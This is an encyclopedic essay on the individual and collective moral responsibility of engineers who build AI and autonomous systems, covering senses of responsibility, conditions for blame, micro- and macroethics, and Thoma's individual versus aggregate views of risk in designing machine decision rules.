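# Individual and collective moral responsibility of engineers who build AI and autonomous systems

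## What responsibility means and who can bear it

When an artificial intelligence (AI) system or an autonomous machine harms someone, people ask who should answer for it. The obvious candidates are the engineers who built it, the company that sold it, the engineering profession, and the public that allowed its use. Engineering ethics, a branch of applied philosophy, covers both whether particular engineers acted wrongly and whether a company, a profession or a society made a bad choice about what to build. In *Ain't No One Here But Us Social Forces*, the philosopher Michael Davis (2010) separates nine meanings of "responsibility" that are relevant to engineers. Six senses matter most for AI, and an invented case shows how someone can be responsible in one sense but not another.

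A carmaker sells a driver-assistance feature that brakes for people in the road. The sensing team writes the software that identifies objects. The team's specification requires the software to label an object a pedestrian only at 90 percent confidence or higher, and to label other uncertain shapes "unclassified". The planning team writes the software that decides when to brake. Its specification calls for braking at pedestrians and vehicles but not at unclassified objects, because braking hard for steam or a drifting plastic bag causes rear-end collisions. The release manager has to ship the feature once both teams' tests pass, and they do. One evening a man crosses the road carrying a mattress over his head. The sensing software is 70 percent confident that the shape is a person, so it labels the shape unclassified. The car does not brake, the driver reacts too late, and the car badly injures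 the man, even though both teams met their specifications and the release manager did what the job required.

The 90 percent threshold, the rule about unclassified objects, the mattress and the driver's slow reaction were all causes of the collision. All of them are responsible in the causal sense, in which a faulty gasket can be responsible for a breakdown without anyone blaming it, to take an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Responsibility*. *Responsibility and Robot Ethics* (2019) treats this usage as a metaphor, because a mere cause, such as the sun when it melts candle wax, cannot answer for anything. People can be mere causes too. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, someone who flips a switch and causes an explosion they had no reason to expect may well not be to blame for it.

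Role responsibility is the set of tasks that comes with a job, such as prescribing the right drug for a doctor or identifying objects for a sensing team. Roles are a common source of forward-looking responsibility, which is a duty to see to it that something happens or does not happen. *Responsibility beyond Control* (van de Poel and Sand, 2023) gives the example of the director of a public transport company, who has to see to it that passengers travel safely. On its account, which follows the political theorist Robert Goodin, she need not drive the buses herself. She is expected to satisfy herself that some process will keep passengers safe (qualified drivers, sound vehicles, regular inspections), check now and then that it still works, and change it when it does not. If she does all this and a storm still wrecks a bus, she has done her duty, because she only has to be able to secure safety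 under normal circumstances.

The people at the carmaker had narrower duties than hers. One team was responsible for the labels, another for the braking, and the manager for the checklist. Nobody was responsible for making sure that the two programs together would stop for a person. Whoever wrote the specifications should have assigned that duty, and the failure to assign it is arguably the worst in the case. A junior engineer might have taken it on unasked. Van de Poel and Sand think this is reasonable, and often admirable, even if she lacks the necessary control at first, provided she can expect to gain it. They do not think that others may normally impose such a duty on her.

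Backward-looking responsibility means answering for something that has already happened. Blame is its most familiar form. Someone who calls the captain responsible for a shipwreck knows that rocks and weather played a part, but thinks the captain is the one who ought to answer for it.

Accountability means having to explain one's conduct to someone entitled to judge it, and it requires less than blame does. If a man suddenly slaps the woman he is talking to, she may fairly ask him why, even if it turns out that a seizure moved his arm. For van de Poel and Sand, a reasonable suspicion that he had control is enough to justify the question. An investigator can therefore demand an explanation from both teams and from the release manager before anyone knows whose decision mattered. Davis gives the example of the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that gave six patients massive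 overdoses in the 1980s, three of whom died. Its manufacturer investigated and issued a detailed analysis, which Davis counts as taking responsibility before anyone knew who was at fault. His account is generous to the company, since the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) lists inadequate follow-up on accident reports among the contributing factors.

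Liability is a legal duty to pay or undergo punishment, and it can exist without moral fault. Davis lists strict liability, for harm that a person caused without fault; vicarious liability, for the fault of someone else, such as an employee; and surety liability, which rests on a contract. Under strict liability, a court could order the carmaker to compensate the injured man even if it found that no employee did anything wrong. Whether a *moral* duty to make amends can also exist without blame is disputed. Van de Poel and Sand cite the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart as tying that duty to blame, and Tony Honoré as holding that causing the harm may sometimes be enough.

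### What blame requires

Most accounts of blame require at least a causal connection between the person and the outcome, knowledge of the possible consequences, and freedom to choose, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The causal connection and the freedom together make up the control condition, which is that the person could have acted otherwise and so affected the outcome. The knowledge condition is that the person knew, or should have known, what the act might cause. Blame also requires that the person did something wrong. A surgeon who loses a patient in a properly conducted operation had control and knew the risk, but she did nothing wrong, so nobody should blame her.

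On these facts alone, the leads of the two teams and the release manager all seem to have had control, since a lower threshold, a more cautious braking rule or a postponed release would each have spared the man. But small additions to the story would excuse any of them.

| | Sensing lead | Planning lead | Release manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control fails if | senior management fixed the 90 percent threshold and the lead had no power to change it | the braking rule came inside a supplier's code, which the team could not edit | the feature shipped automatically once the tests passed |
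| Knowledge fails if | no available test or road data included a person behind a bulky load | the sensing team never mentioned that real people could arrive as "unclassified" | both test reports showed a pass, and nothing in them hinted at a problem |
| Wrongdoing fails if | a careful engineer, weighing missed people against false alarms, would have chosen the same threshold | on the best evidence at the time, the rule prevented more injuries than it caused | the manager insisted on a joint test of the two programs, and it found nothing |

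A person is excused from blame if any one entry in their column is true, and different people can have different excuses. If management fixed the threshold, nobody told the planning lead about unclassified people, and the manager took every reasonable care, then none of the three people whose work injured a man is to blame. This is an example of the problem of many hands, the difficulty of holding any one person responsible for a harm to which many contributed.

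These conditions are hard to define precisely. Philosophers argued for centuries over what "could have acted otherwise" means. In 1969 Harry Frankfurt denied that responsibility requires the ability to act otherwise, using an example recounted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on moral responsibility. Black wants Jones to perform a certain action and can force him to, but sees that Jones will do it anyway and never steps in. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he seems responsible because he acted on his own. Critics ask how Black can know in advance what Jones will do. If some sign guarantees Jones's choice, then anyone who thinks that determinism rules out responsibility will deny that Jones is responsible. If the sign guarantees nothing, Jones could have chosen differently. Van de Poel and Sand favor a weaker notion of control, taken from John Fischer and Mark Ravizza.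 It requires that the act come from the person's own capacity to respond to reasons and that the outcome depend in the right way on the act, but not that the person had an alternative.

Something like this comes up at work. Suppose a director would have shipped a feature even if the release manager had refused to sign off. The parallel with Jones is loose, since the manager could still have refused. But if she signed willingly, knowing of the danger, "they would have shipped it anyway" is a poor excuse for signing.

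To be blameworthy, a person plausibly has to be aware of what she is doing, its moral significance, its consequences and the alternatives, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility*. The planning lead might know that the car ignores unclassified objects without knowing that some of those objects are people. Philosophers disagree about how much awareness blame requires. The views in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* range from requiring awareness that the conduct is wrong, all things considered, to requiring only the capacity to notice what makes it wrong.

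"Should have known" leans toward the weaker end, and what it covers changes with experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on computing describes a programmer who released an experimental "worm", a program that copies itself, that spread across the internet much faster than he had expected. Worms were new then, so it was debatable whether he had been negligent. Nobody would accept the same excuse today. Davis finds this pattern throughout engineering, where engineers tolerate a serious mistake once, if the person took reasonable care, but treat its repetition as a kind of incompetence. Once the case of the man with the mattress is widely known, the next carmaker's sensing lead will be much less able to plead ignorance.

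Davis also denies that responsibility requires choice or knowledge. He imagines driving carefully when a cat runs out from between parked cars. He brakes too late and kills it. He could not have avoided the accident or known that the cat was there, but he thinks he ought to stop, see whether he can help and perhaps call the police, because he caused the death. He concludes that choice and knowledge are reasons for assigning responsibility, stronger in some contexts than in others, rather than requirements. The example is persuasive about the driver's duty to respond, but nobody has to *blame* a careful driver, and Davis grants that a negligent one would owe more. The example is therefore evidence against requiring control and knowledge for every kind of responsibility, but not against requiring them for blame. At the carmaker, everyone involved would owe the injured man an honest account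 of what happened, even if, according to the table, all of them were excused.

### Who can bear responsibility

The standard example of someone who can bear responsibility is an adult human being. *Responsibility and Robot Ethics* names three groups of capacities that a bearer needs: the ability to communicate, autonomy (which includes awareness of context and consequences) and judgement. People have these capacities to different degrees, and on this account responsibility also comes in degrees.

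According to the 2023 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on computing, most philosophers deny that present computer systems are moral agents that can be held responsible, though their reasons differ. Robert Sparrow argues that a machine cannot suffer, so nobody can punish it. Carissa Véliz calls machines "moral zombies", which act like moral agents but feel nothing. Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä argue that machines lack the autonomy a moral agent needs because their capacities come from engineering and programming. Joanna Bryson grants that people may be able to build a machine with the right capacities, but sees no good reason to do it. Daniel Dennett, by contrast, argued in 1997 that a computer able to reflect on its own beliefs and desires could be morally responsible, and John Sullins would consider a robot nurse a full moral agent if it understood its duties. Luciano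 Floridi and J. W. Sanders take the middle position that artificial agents, like dogs, can be "accountable" without being responsible. By "accountable" they mean that people may correct, modify or delete the agents, not that the agents owe anyone an explanation. More capable systems might meet the tests that Dennett and Sullins set, but greater capability alone would not answer the objections of Sparrow or of Hakli and Mäkelä. A separate dispute is whether learning systems create a "responsibility gap", in which no *human* is responsible either.

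An organised group may also be able to bear responsibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* (2005) sets out the view of the philosopher Peter French, who looks for procedures by which the group can choose a course of action, standards of conduct that it enforces on its members, and defined roles that carry powers. A carmaker has all three. Among sceptics, H. D. Lewis called collective responsibility "barbarous" in 1948, and Jan Narveson holds that only individuals can literally bear full responsibility. Defenders reply that some companies are group agents, meaning organisations with procedures for forming judgements and acting on them.

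An unorganised collection of people has no such procedures, and French would not hold it responsible. Virginia Held disagrees. When strangers watch an attack that they could stop together but not alone, she blames them, as a group, for failing to organise themselves. Test drivers at several carmakers might be in a similar position if each had seen a car fail to detect a person carrying a bulky load and none had reported it. Their case is less certain than Held's, however. Stanley Bates pointed out that her bystanders are not so random, because they face the same challenge and can talk to one another. Test drivers in different cities may not know about each other.

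Collective responsibility belongs to a group as such, while shared responsibility belongs to each of its members. If the carmaker is collectively responsible for never checking how the two programs worked together, it remains responsible when its staff change. David Cooper's defence of collective responsibility relies on the fact that a group can outlast any particular set of members. Even after both leads and the manager had moved to other jobs, the company would still owe the injured man an apology and the owners of its cars a repair. It does not follow that those three are to blame, let alone someone in the payroll office. But if all three had known about unclassified pedestrians and kept quiet, they would share responsibility, and the injured man could say what each of them did wrong. Davis observes that several people can split a compensation bill, but sharing responsibility may not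 reduce the blame each deserves or the obligation of each to explain their own part.

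## Engineers' own conduct and society's choices about technology

Suppose a test engineer at the carmaker had noticed that the software missed people with bulky loads and had deleted the failed runs from her report. We could condemn her conduct without considering society's choices about technology. Now suppose instead that everyone at the company was honest and careful, but the state had allowed driver-assistance features onto public roads without discussing how many missed pedestrians it would accept. The man with the mattress might still have a complaint, though not about anyone's conduct at work. Engineering ethicists classify the deleted test runs as a matter of microethics and the state's decision as a matter of macroethics.

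Herkert (2004), in *Microethics, Macroethics, and Professional Engineering Societies*, defines microethics as the ethics of individuals and of relations inside the engineering profession, and macroethics as the profession's collective responsibility to society and society's own decisions about technology. He uses three frames of reference, the individual, the professional and the social. The professional frame includes both microethical issues, such as how engineers treat a colleague who reports a danger, and macroethical ones, such as what engineers as a body owe the public.

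### Where the two terms come from

In a paper in Brumsen and Roeser's *Research in Ethics and Engineering* (2004), Herkert and Brian O'Connell trace the terms "micro-ethics" and "macro-ethics" to earlier writers. In 1980 the ethicist John Ladd used "micro-ethics" for an individual professional's dealings with clients, colleagues and employers, and "macro-ethics" for the problems that members of a profession face as a group in their relation to society. Both terms concern professionals, so a vote in parliament has no obvious place in Ladd's scheme. In 1995 the engineer Vanderburg used "microlevel" for the analysis of individual technologies or practitioners and "macrolevel" for the analysis of technology as a whole, which left out the profession. Herkert combines the two schemes, so his micro-ethics and macro-ethics each cover a mixture of subjects.

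The ethicist Richard De George divided the field differently. He separated "ethics in engineering", the actions of individual engineers, from "ethics of engineering", which covers everything about the profession, both internal and external. If an engineering society abandons a member who reported a danger, De George would group that failure with the profession's duties to the public, while Herkert would group it with bribery. Neither is mistaken, but anyone who reads that a problem is "macroethical" has to check which definition the writer is using.

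These writers wanted the distinction because they thought engineering ethics had become too narrow. The political philosopher Langdon Winner complained in 1990 that the subject consisted largely of case studies about individual dilemmas. A typical case presents an already defined choice, such as whether to sign off on a faulty part. Winner wanted engineers to join others in "defining what the crucial choices are that confront technological society", as Herkert quotes him. O'Connell and Herkert found the same narrowness in the definitions of two leading textbooks and in Michael Davis's aims for teaching the subject, which are sensitivity to ethical issues, knowledge of standards, better judgement and the willpower to act, all qualities of a single person. They add that computer ethics took the broader view early, since James Moor's 1985 definition of the field included both personal and social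 policies for using computers. But they think that, in gaining this breadth, computer ethics stayed further from the daily practice of the people it was meant to guide.

In his 1980 essay *The Quest for a Code of Professional Ethics: An Intellectual and Moral Confusion*, Ladd argued that codes of ethics help draw attention away from a profession's macroethical problems and toward its microethical ones. He also thought it was an intellectual confusion to suppose that a profession could settle ethical principles by agreement or authority, since only argument can settle them. Codes can mix the two levels of problem. Davis cites a clause from the codes of American mechanical and civil engineers that requires engineers to strive to comply with the principles of sustainable development in their professional work. Sustainable development is one of Herkert's standard examples of a macroethical issue,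 yet the clause makes it a duty of the individual engineer, who may have no say over what her employer makes or charges.

### Six decisions about AI

In engineering practice, Herkert lists health and safety, and bribes and gifts, as microethical issues, and sustainable development and product liability as macroethical ones. In scientific research, he lists integrity and fair credit as microethical issues, and human cloning and nanoscience as macroethical ones. The table sorts six invented decisions about AI in the same way.

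| Decision | Frame | Kind | Closest example in Herkert |
|---|---|---|---|
| An engineer deletes failed runs from a safety report | Individual | Micro | Integrity |
| An engineer tells her manager about a fault in a system already on sale | Individual | Micro | Health and safety |
| An engineering society decides whether to help a member whose employer fired him for reporting a fault | Professional | Micro | Support for engineers who act ethically |
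| Several engineering societies adopt a joint position on how much water and power data centers should use | Professional | Macro | Sustainable development |
| A legislature decides who pays when a driverless car injures someone | Social | Macro | Product liability |
| A government allows the release of a medical chatbot to the whole population | Social | Macro | Human cloning, as a question of what to permit |

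An issue can be microethical however many people it puts at risk. Deleting failed runs could injure thousands, but it is microethical because the wrong lies in one person's dishonesty. A rough test for whether an issue is microethical is whether it would disappear if every engineer involved behaved impeccably. No one would have deleted the runs, but the legislature would still have to decide who pays for injuries, because cars built by careful engineers also sometimes hit people.

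The chatbot is the hardest item to place. A company often decides on a release, and if no law requires it to ask permission, it makes the choice for everyone. Herkert's three frames cover individuals, the profession and society, but have no separate place for the company, which is a weakness in a scheme for sorting decisions about AI. We can repair it by asking whether the company's staff behaved properly in preparing the release, and whether a company should have been the one to decide.

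Good conduct by the staff would not answer the second question. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, in Brumsen and Roeser's collection, proposes that such decisions should expose nobody to a risk unless it belongs to an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Suppose the chatbot helps most patients but leads a rural clinic to close, and some of the clinic's patients cannot use a chatbot. Those patients would bear a risk without benefiting, so the release might fail Hansson's condition even if the engineers tested the system thoroughly and reported every fault.

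### Devon's social ethics

Engineering ethicist Richard Devon proposed studying society's choices about technology through social ethics, which he defined as the ethical study of the options people have in their "social arrangements for decision-making". He says traditional engineering ethics has tended to focus on what makes a good engineer good, whereas a social ethics of technology is concerned with what makes a good technology good. He uses abortion to illustrate the role of social arrangements. Opponents hold that the act is wrong whoever chooses it, while supporters of legal abortion, as he describes them, take a position on who should decide, which is a position about arrangements.

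Devon then reinterprets the standard disasters of engineering ethics. The crew of the space shuttle *Challenger* launched without knowing about a new and considerable risk, so they had not given informed consent. The skywalk of the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City failed because of a bad design change that nobody checked. Devon considers the change itself one failing and argues that the lack of any check showed that the arrangements for making decisions were inadequate. Engineers at subcontractors for the DC-10 airliner had concerns about the aircraft but no legal means of reporting them to the Federal Aviation Administration, which oversaw its safety, so advice to speak up would have been of limited use to them.

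He recommends two values for improving such arrangements. Cognizance means understanding a technology's uses and effects as fully as possible, and inclusion means having the right people take part in the decision. One model for inclusion comes from Denmark, which experimented with lay groups on subjects such as genetic engineering. Experts in the field could not be members, but the groups summoned them to testify and then reported to parliament. Members asked who would own the technology, who would gain and lose from it, and what it would mean for the next generation.

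Brumsen and Roeser accept Devon's point that procedure deserves study alongside individual conduct, but they conclude that it is not enough by itself, because a sound procedure can still produce a bad decision. A lay group could listen to everyone and still approve a dangerous chatbot. Devon is also a little hasty in saying that none of the disasters reduces well to a problem of individual ethics. Perhaps none does entirely, but if it was somebody's job to check the skywalk and that person did not, the firm's poor arrangements do not make the omission acceptable.

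### Davis's objection

Davis takes the title of *Ain't No One Here But Us Social Forces* from an old vaudeville joke. A farmer with a shotgun asks who is in his henhouse, and a hobo stealing eggs answers, "Ain't no one here but us chickens!" Davis thinks engineers do much the same thing when they explain a harm by pointing to "technology" or "the organization." He does not mention Herkert or the word macroethics, but one of the works he criticizes is a 2000 paper by Lynch and Kline, whom O'Connell and Herkert count among the scholars who had begun to address macroethical issues.

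Lynch and Kline observed that most engineers work under constraints from corporate culture and are rarely free of cost and schedule pressure. Davis does not dispute this but denies that it removes responsibility, for three reasons. First, an engineer can always refuse to prepare a plan, even if refusing would ruin her career, and having no attractive choice is morally different from having no choice. Second, employers hire engineers for their judgement, which is only necessary when there are at least two ways to proceed. If there were only one, a technician could do the work. Third, people who watch engineers at work find that many of their decisions are final, because superiors do not examine them closely unless something is clearly wrong.

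Davis responds similarly to the excuse that "if I don't do this, someone else will". He says engineers have adopted common standards, so an employer who wants to break one will struggle to find a competent and ethical replacement. That depends on how widely engineers actually hold to the standard, which Davis mostly takes for granted. He also replies, without relying on that assumption, that what someone else would have done does not change what the engineer did. The same is true of the release manager whose director would have shipped the feature anyway.

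One excuse is that market pressure prevents a single engineer from making her company adopt sustainable practices that would raise the price of its product. Davis accepts this argument for many decisions, as long as engineers are individuals with no power to coordinate. But he replies that they also belong to a profession, which can set a standard for all employers at once and ask insurers or the government to enforce it if market pressure undermines it. This defense of individual responsibility relies on collective action, which is macroethics by Herkert's definition because it concerns what the profession as a body does for society.

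Macroethicists can therefore accept most of what he says. Devon offers social ethics as a complement to individual ethics, and it does not excuse the engineer who deleted the failed runs. Santa Clara University's *Occidental Engineering Case Study Part 7* similarly distinguishes responsibility *within* institutions from responsibility *for* institutions. If lying is wrong, it is wrong however many people are involved. It is harder to say who must disclose an unpleasant truth when several people could, and a well-designed institution would have decided that in advance.

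Devon also objects that the individual approach tends to leave an engineer with a choice between loyalty to her employer and public whistleblowing. He thinks this disempowers her because it hides other ways of dealing with the conflict. Herkert adds that engineers who act on their codes of ethics are often demoted, fired or blacklisted, and that many writers think it unreasonable to expect them to be "moral heroes". These objections are a reason to build companies where speaking up is less risky, but they don't show that an engineer may keep quiet.

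Another part of the objection is about usefulness. In *Davis Discussant Remarks*, Davis (2010) called two talks about social justice in engineering too abstract to persuade engineers or be useful to them. The criticism has some force. "Society should decide democratically about driverless cars" gives the head of the sensing team no specific task. Devon's better suggestions avoid this problem because they are about project management: who checks a design change, who attends the meeting, and where a subcontractor's warning goes.

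How much engineers should decide remains in dispute. Davis holds that their responsibility is largely what they have taken on as a profession, and he declines to say whether they have taken on too much or too little. He also sets aside the helplessness argument as it applies to society as a whole. Both questions are central for macroethicists. Herkert reports that a founder of an international engineering partnership on sustainable development portrayed engineers as the best judges of all the relevant knowledge. He considers such views technocratic, and early engineering statements on sustainable development did neglect social justice. A profession can take on responsibility with the best intentions and end up making choices that belong to the public. The macroethicists have the stronger case on this point, but Davis is right that the public's failure to choose well does not excuse an engineer's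 dishonesty or carelessness.

### A decision on both sides of the line

Devon describes a dispute in the magazine *IEEE Spectrum* in 1996 and 1997. At a roundtable of engineering ethics experts, two participants indicated that they personally opposed work on technologies such as chemical weapons, and even on a county jail. Several engineers wrote in to defend such work and accused the two of having "confused a political stance with ethics". The letter writers saw whether a job should exist as a political question and limited ethics to how an engineer does the job.

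That separation is hard to maintain for an engineer deciding whether to take a job. Suppose an employer asks her to write the targeting software for an autonomous weapon. Her choice is as individual as any in the table, but she can hardly make it well without a view on whether anyone should have such weapons, which is a question for society. Her choice does not settle that question, because the company may find someone else if she refuses, and the state may later ban the weapon if she accepts.

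The distinction between microethics, which concerns engineers' own conduct, and macroethics, which concerns society's choices about technology, separates questions more clearly than it separates acts. An engineer's decision can raise both kinds of question, and a good answer to one can accompany a bad answer to the other. She might write careful code and report every test honestly for a weapon that nobody should build, and people who look only at conduct could mistake her honesty for a reason to approve of the weapon. If another engineer falsified a test on a braking system that every car ought to have, people who look only at social value could overlook the fraud because the brakes are a good idea.

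The levels also affect each other. O'Connell and Herkert warn that a product liability policy might make it harder for engineers to do their jobs ethically, and so endanger the public. For example, if courts counted any internal memo about a fault heavily against the company, engineers might stop writing such memos. O'Connell and Herkert also warn that if engineers took their duty to avoid harm to mean that all technology must be free of risk, society would have to do without much that it needs.

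Whitbeck (2004), in *Responsibility and Creativity in Engineering*, suggests ways for an individual to act on both levels at once. Role responsibility, which she follows Ladd in calling "official responsibility", passes completely to whoever holds the post next. A job description could require unethical behaviour, but the person in the job would still have a professional responsibility to draw attention to safety problems. Whitbeck also gives engineers a responsibility to promote public understanding of technology, an individual duty that helps the public choose. And she compares moral problems to design problems, which rarely have a single correct solution and do not come with a list of options. The engineer with the weapons contract could do more than accept or refuse. She could propose that a person approve every target, or ask for an outside review before the work starts. This partly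 answers Winner's complaint from within microethics, because it asks her to help shape the choice.

### A different meaning in AI research

Some AI researchers define micro-ethics and macro-ethics differently. Dubljević, Ajmeri and colleagues (2021), in *Moral and Social Ramifications of Autonomous Vehicles*, take their distinction from Chopra and Singh. For them, micro-ethics concerns morally charged interactions between relatively small numbers of individuals, and macro-ethics concerns the ethics of systems. They say there may be no sharp cutoff between the two, only clear examples of each. Their example of micro-ethics is the trolley problem, in which a vehicle cannot avoid harming someone and the question is whom. Their macro-ethics includes distributive justice, such as how a society should share goods and opportunities when automation removes jobs.

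Herkert sorts issues mainly by whether an engineer, the profession or society has to answer for them. Chopra and Singh's version, as Dubljević and colleagues present it, sorts them by the scale of the interaction. The two schemes often classify an issue the same way. Under both, a bribe to a safety inspector is microethical and the effect of driverless trucks on employment is macroethical. But Chopra and Singh's version no longer frames issues in terms of the profession, and the trolley problem may leave out the engineer too, since it is about the people in the car and on the road. AI researchers can write about "micro-ethics" at length without asking whether the people who built the car were honest about its tests. Herkert counts an engineering society's refusal to help a whistleblower as microethical, but under Chopra and Singh's version it would probably count as the ethics of a system.

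Dubljević and colleagues used their macro-ethics to ask who had been left out of the discussion. Earlier research on the social effects of autonomous vehicles had mostly consulted experts, some of whom described driving jobs as unsatisfying and potentially unhealthy. Between December 2019 and March 2020, the team interviewed four truck drivers and five Uber or Lyft drivers. Most saw their work as a net good for themselves and for society, and many opposed full automation. The nine drivers, several of them students earning extra money, do not represent drivers in general. Still, one Uber or Lyft driver gave an answer that a trolley case could not have produced. He said that the solution to transportation problems was public transportation, not self-driving cars. He rejected the choice he was given and proposed a different one, which is close to what Winner had wanted engineers to help people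 do.

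## Designing for one case or for every case

A human driver who sees a shape in the road but can't identify it decides how hard to brake in that one case, while a planning lead at a carmaker writes a braking rule for every car the company sells. The best choice for the driver can differ from the best rule for all the cars, even when everyone agrees on the facts and on the value of a life. Thoma (2022) demonstrates this with two simple cases in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*.

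Thoma starts from the idea that a machine which cannot bear responsibility itself is a moral proxy, meaning that it decides on behalf of some person or group. The moral proxy problem is that it is often unclear who that is. It might be what she calls low-level agents, such as the user of a self-driving car or the rescue coordinator whom a machine replaces, or high-level agents, such as designers and regulators, who can set the behaviour of many machines at once. A designer who takes the individual view considers each decision as the user would face it, while one who takes the aggregate view adds up the results of all the machines' decisions.

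### One rescue and a hundred

In Thoma's first case, an automated rescue centre can send its team to only one of two accidents. At the first, the team will certainly save one person. At the second, it has a 50 percent chance of saving three people, and otherwise it will save nobody. Choosing the second saves 1.5 people on average, so a machine that maximizes the expected number of lives saved will always choose it. Thoma thinks many human coordinators would choose the first, and that this would be neither irrational nor immoral.

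Accepting a lower average to avoid the worst result is called risk aversion. With money, it often has a simple explanation. Someone may prefer a certain £100 to a 50 percent chance of £300 because the first £100 would do more for her than the next £200. That explanation doesn't apply at the rescue centre if the third life saved is worth as much as the first. Thoma calls risk aversion without this explanation "pure" risk aversion, and the standard approach to designing artificial agents rules it out. Designers specify a measure of how well the system is doing, then program or train it to maximize the expected value of that measure. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook defines a rational agent in much the same way. An engineer who follows this approach has already chosen the second accident, perhaps without noticing that there was a choice.

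Suppose a designer has to settle 100 such choices with a single rule, and each rescue succeeds or fails independently. Always choosing the first accident saves 100 people. Always choosing the second saves 150 on average, and it saves fewer than 100 only if at most 33 of the 100 attempts succeed. The chance of that is the sum of C(100, k)/2^100 for k from 0 to 33, which is about 0.04 percent. Thoma gives it as less than 0.5 percent. A designer who chose the certain option would give up 50 lives on average to avoid a 1 in 2,300 chance of doing worse.

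Repetition has this effect because the gamble's average lead grows in proportion to the number of rescues, while the standard deviation grows only with the square root of that number. In a single rescue, the lead is half a life and the standard deviation is 1.5 lives, so luck decides which option saves more lives. Over 100 rescues, the lead is 50 lives and the standard deviation is 15.

| Number of choices | Saved by the certain option | Chance that the gamble saves fewer, at 50% success | The same, at 34% success |
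|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 66% |
| 10 | 10 | 17% | 54% |
| 100 | 100 | 0.04% | 46% |

The last column uses a variant that Thoma offers to readers who doubt that the certain option is reasonable even once. With a 34 percent chance of saving three, the gamble still has the higher average, 1.02 lives, but few people would blame a coordinator for taking the sure rescue. In this variant, 100 repetitions hardly help, and it would take roughly 27,000 to bring the chance of doing worse than the sure rescue down to 1 percent. This is consistent with Thoma's claim, which is only that the risk becomes very small at some point, but it means that setting a rule for many cases is not enough to make risk aversion unreasonable. A regional centre that expects a few dozen such rescues could sensibly prefer the certain option when the difference in averages is this small.

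### One lane change and 100,000

In the second case, a self-driving car in the left lane of a British dual carriageway approaches a person stumbling at the roadside. Another car, carrying two people, is coming up from behind in the right lane. If the self-driving car stays in its lane, it has a 0.3 percent chance of killing the pedestrian. If it changes lanes, it has a 0.1 percent chance of a crash that kills both people in the other car. The expected number of deaths is 0.003 for staying and 0.002 for changing, so the standard approach recommends changing lanes. Thoma thinks many people would stay in the left lane to rule out killing two people.

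Over 100,000 such encounters, staying in the lane kills 300 people on average and changing lanes kills 200. The chance that staying kills fewer than 250 is about 0.14 percent, slightly above the "<0.1%" that Thoma gives, but the difference doesn't affect her argument. The chance that changing lanes kills more than 250 is about 0.7 percent, as she says. If the two totals are independent, the chance that changing lanes would kill more people than staying is about 1 in 10,000.

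The intuition behind this case is weaker than the one about the rescue centre. Staying is three times as likely to kill somebody, and a driver who would stay anyway may be reluctant to endanger two people who were safe until she moved, rather than risk averse. Thoma stipulates that all other moral factors are equal, but they may still influence a reader's intuitions. She also offers no survey of what people would do. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) cites experiments by Holt and Laury in which 56 to 81 percent of participants were risk averse, but those experiments were about money, so they are only indirect evidence about lives.

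The arithmetic also assumes that the probabilities are right and the encounters are independent, which is doubtful when every car runs the same software. Suppose the software underestimates how fast other cars approach from behind, and the true chance of a fatal crash is 0.2 percent. Changing lanes then kills 400 people on average, more than staying does, and the errors don't cancel out over many encounters because every car makes the same one. A designer who is neutral about the risk in each lane change can still have good reason to be cautious about an estimate that all the cars share.

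Thoma sets aside how the risks fall on different people, but the aggregate view is stronger when the case is considered from a potential victim's position. Someone who is equally likely to be any of the people in danger is a third less likely to die if all the cars change lanes. A dislike of killing two people at once gives her no reason to accept a higher risk for herself. A regulator could therefore defend the lane-changing rule to most people by saying that it makes them safer. This defence would fail for someone who is often in a car and never walks beside a road, because she would be safer if the cars stayed in their lane.

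### Who answers for the rule

Suppose the designers defer to users who would rather stay in the lane, and about 100 more people die over the 100,000 encounters. Thoma thinks there is something unfair about holding the designers responsible for that total, because they did what each user would have wanted. Now suppose the designers take the aggregate view, and a machine takes a risky option that could have saved three people but saves nobody. It seems unfair to hold the user responsible for a gamble that she would have refused and that only makes sense across many machines. Thoma thinks anyone who will be held responsible has some claim to have the decision framed from their own perspective. When the two perspectives lead to different designs, designers cannot satisfy both claims.

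This is a problem for the popular view that designers and users simply share responsibility for what a machine does. Thoma quotes Mariarosaria Taddeo and Luciano Floridi: "With distributed agency comes distributed responsibility." Under "The Rules", a set of principles about responsibility for computing artifacts, the two groups also share responsibility.

Her objection works well if designers and users share responsibility for the same choice, but less well if they answer for different ones. The designers chose a rule for 100,000 encounters, so people can fairly ask them to justify its total effect, including their decision to defer to users. A user chose to buy the car and switch it on, perhaps knowing how it would behave. Thoma grants this in a footnote, though she finds it natural for users to resist responsibility for features that make sense only across many cars. She also notes that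 if designers tried to follow users' values without giving users any control, most of the responsibility would still lie with the designers. Dividing responsibility by choice removes much of the unfairness, but it does not tell the designers which rule to write, and Thoma is right that they have to pick one.

She does not choose between the individual and aggregate views for them. She points out, in favour of the individual view, that reasonable people disagree about risk and that a liberal state should hesitate to impose one answer. Users are also closer to the harm than designers are, and have to live with the memory of it. On the other side, designers do make the compound choice, whether or not they think of it that way. Luck also partly determines which cars meet a dangerous situation, and Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin take this as a reason not to hold only the unlucky users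 responsible. The aggregate view's drawback is that companies and governments gain control over decisions that people used to make for themselves.

Clatterbuck and colleagues build on Thoma's work in their study of AI agents that carry out complex tasks with little supervision. They distinguish proxy agents, which copy the user's attitude to risk, from off-the-shelf tools, whose attitude to risk the developer sets or constrains. An assistant that sends emails in someone's name represents her, so it should take the risks she would take. An investment tool can be more like a pension plan, in which experts offer a conservative, a moderate and an aggressive portfolio but nothing that is all stocks. Proxies with guardrails fall in between, following the user's attitude to risk unless it is unreasonable. For example, a self-driving car should not go 30 miles per hour over the speed limit just because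 its owner likes to.

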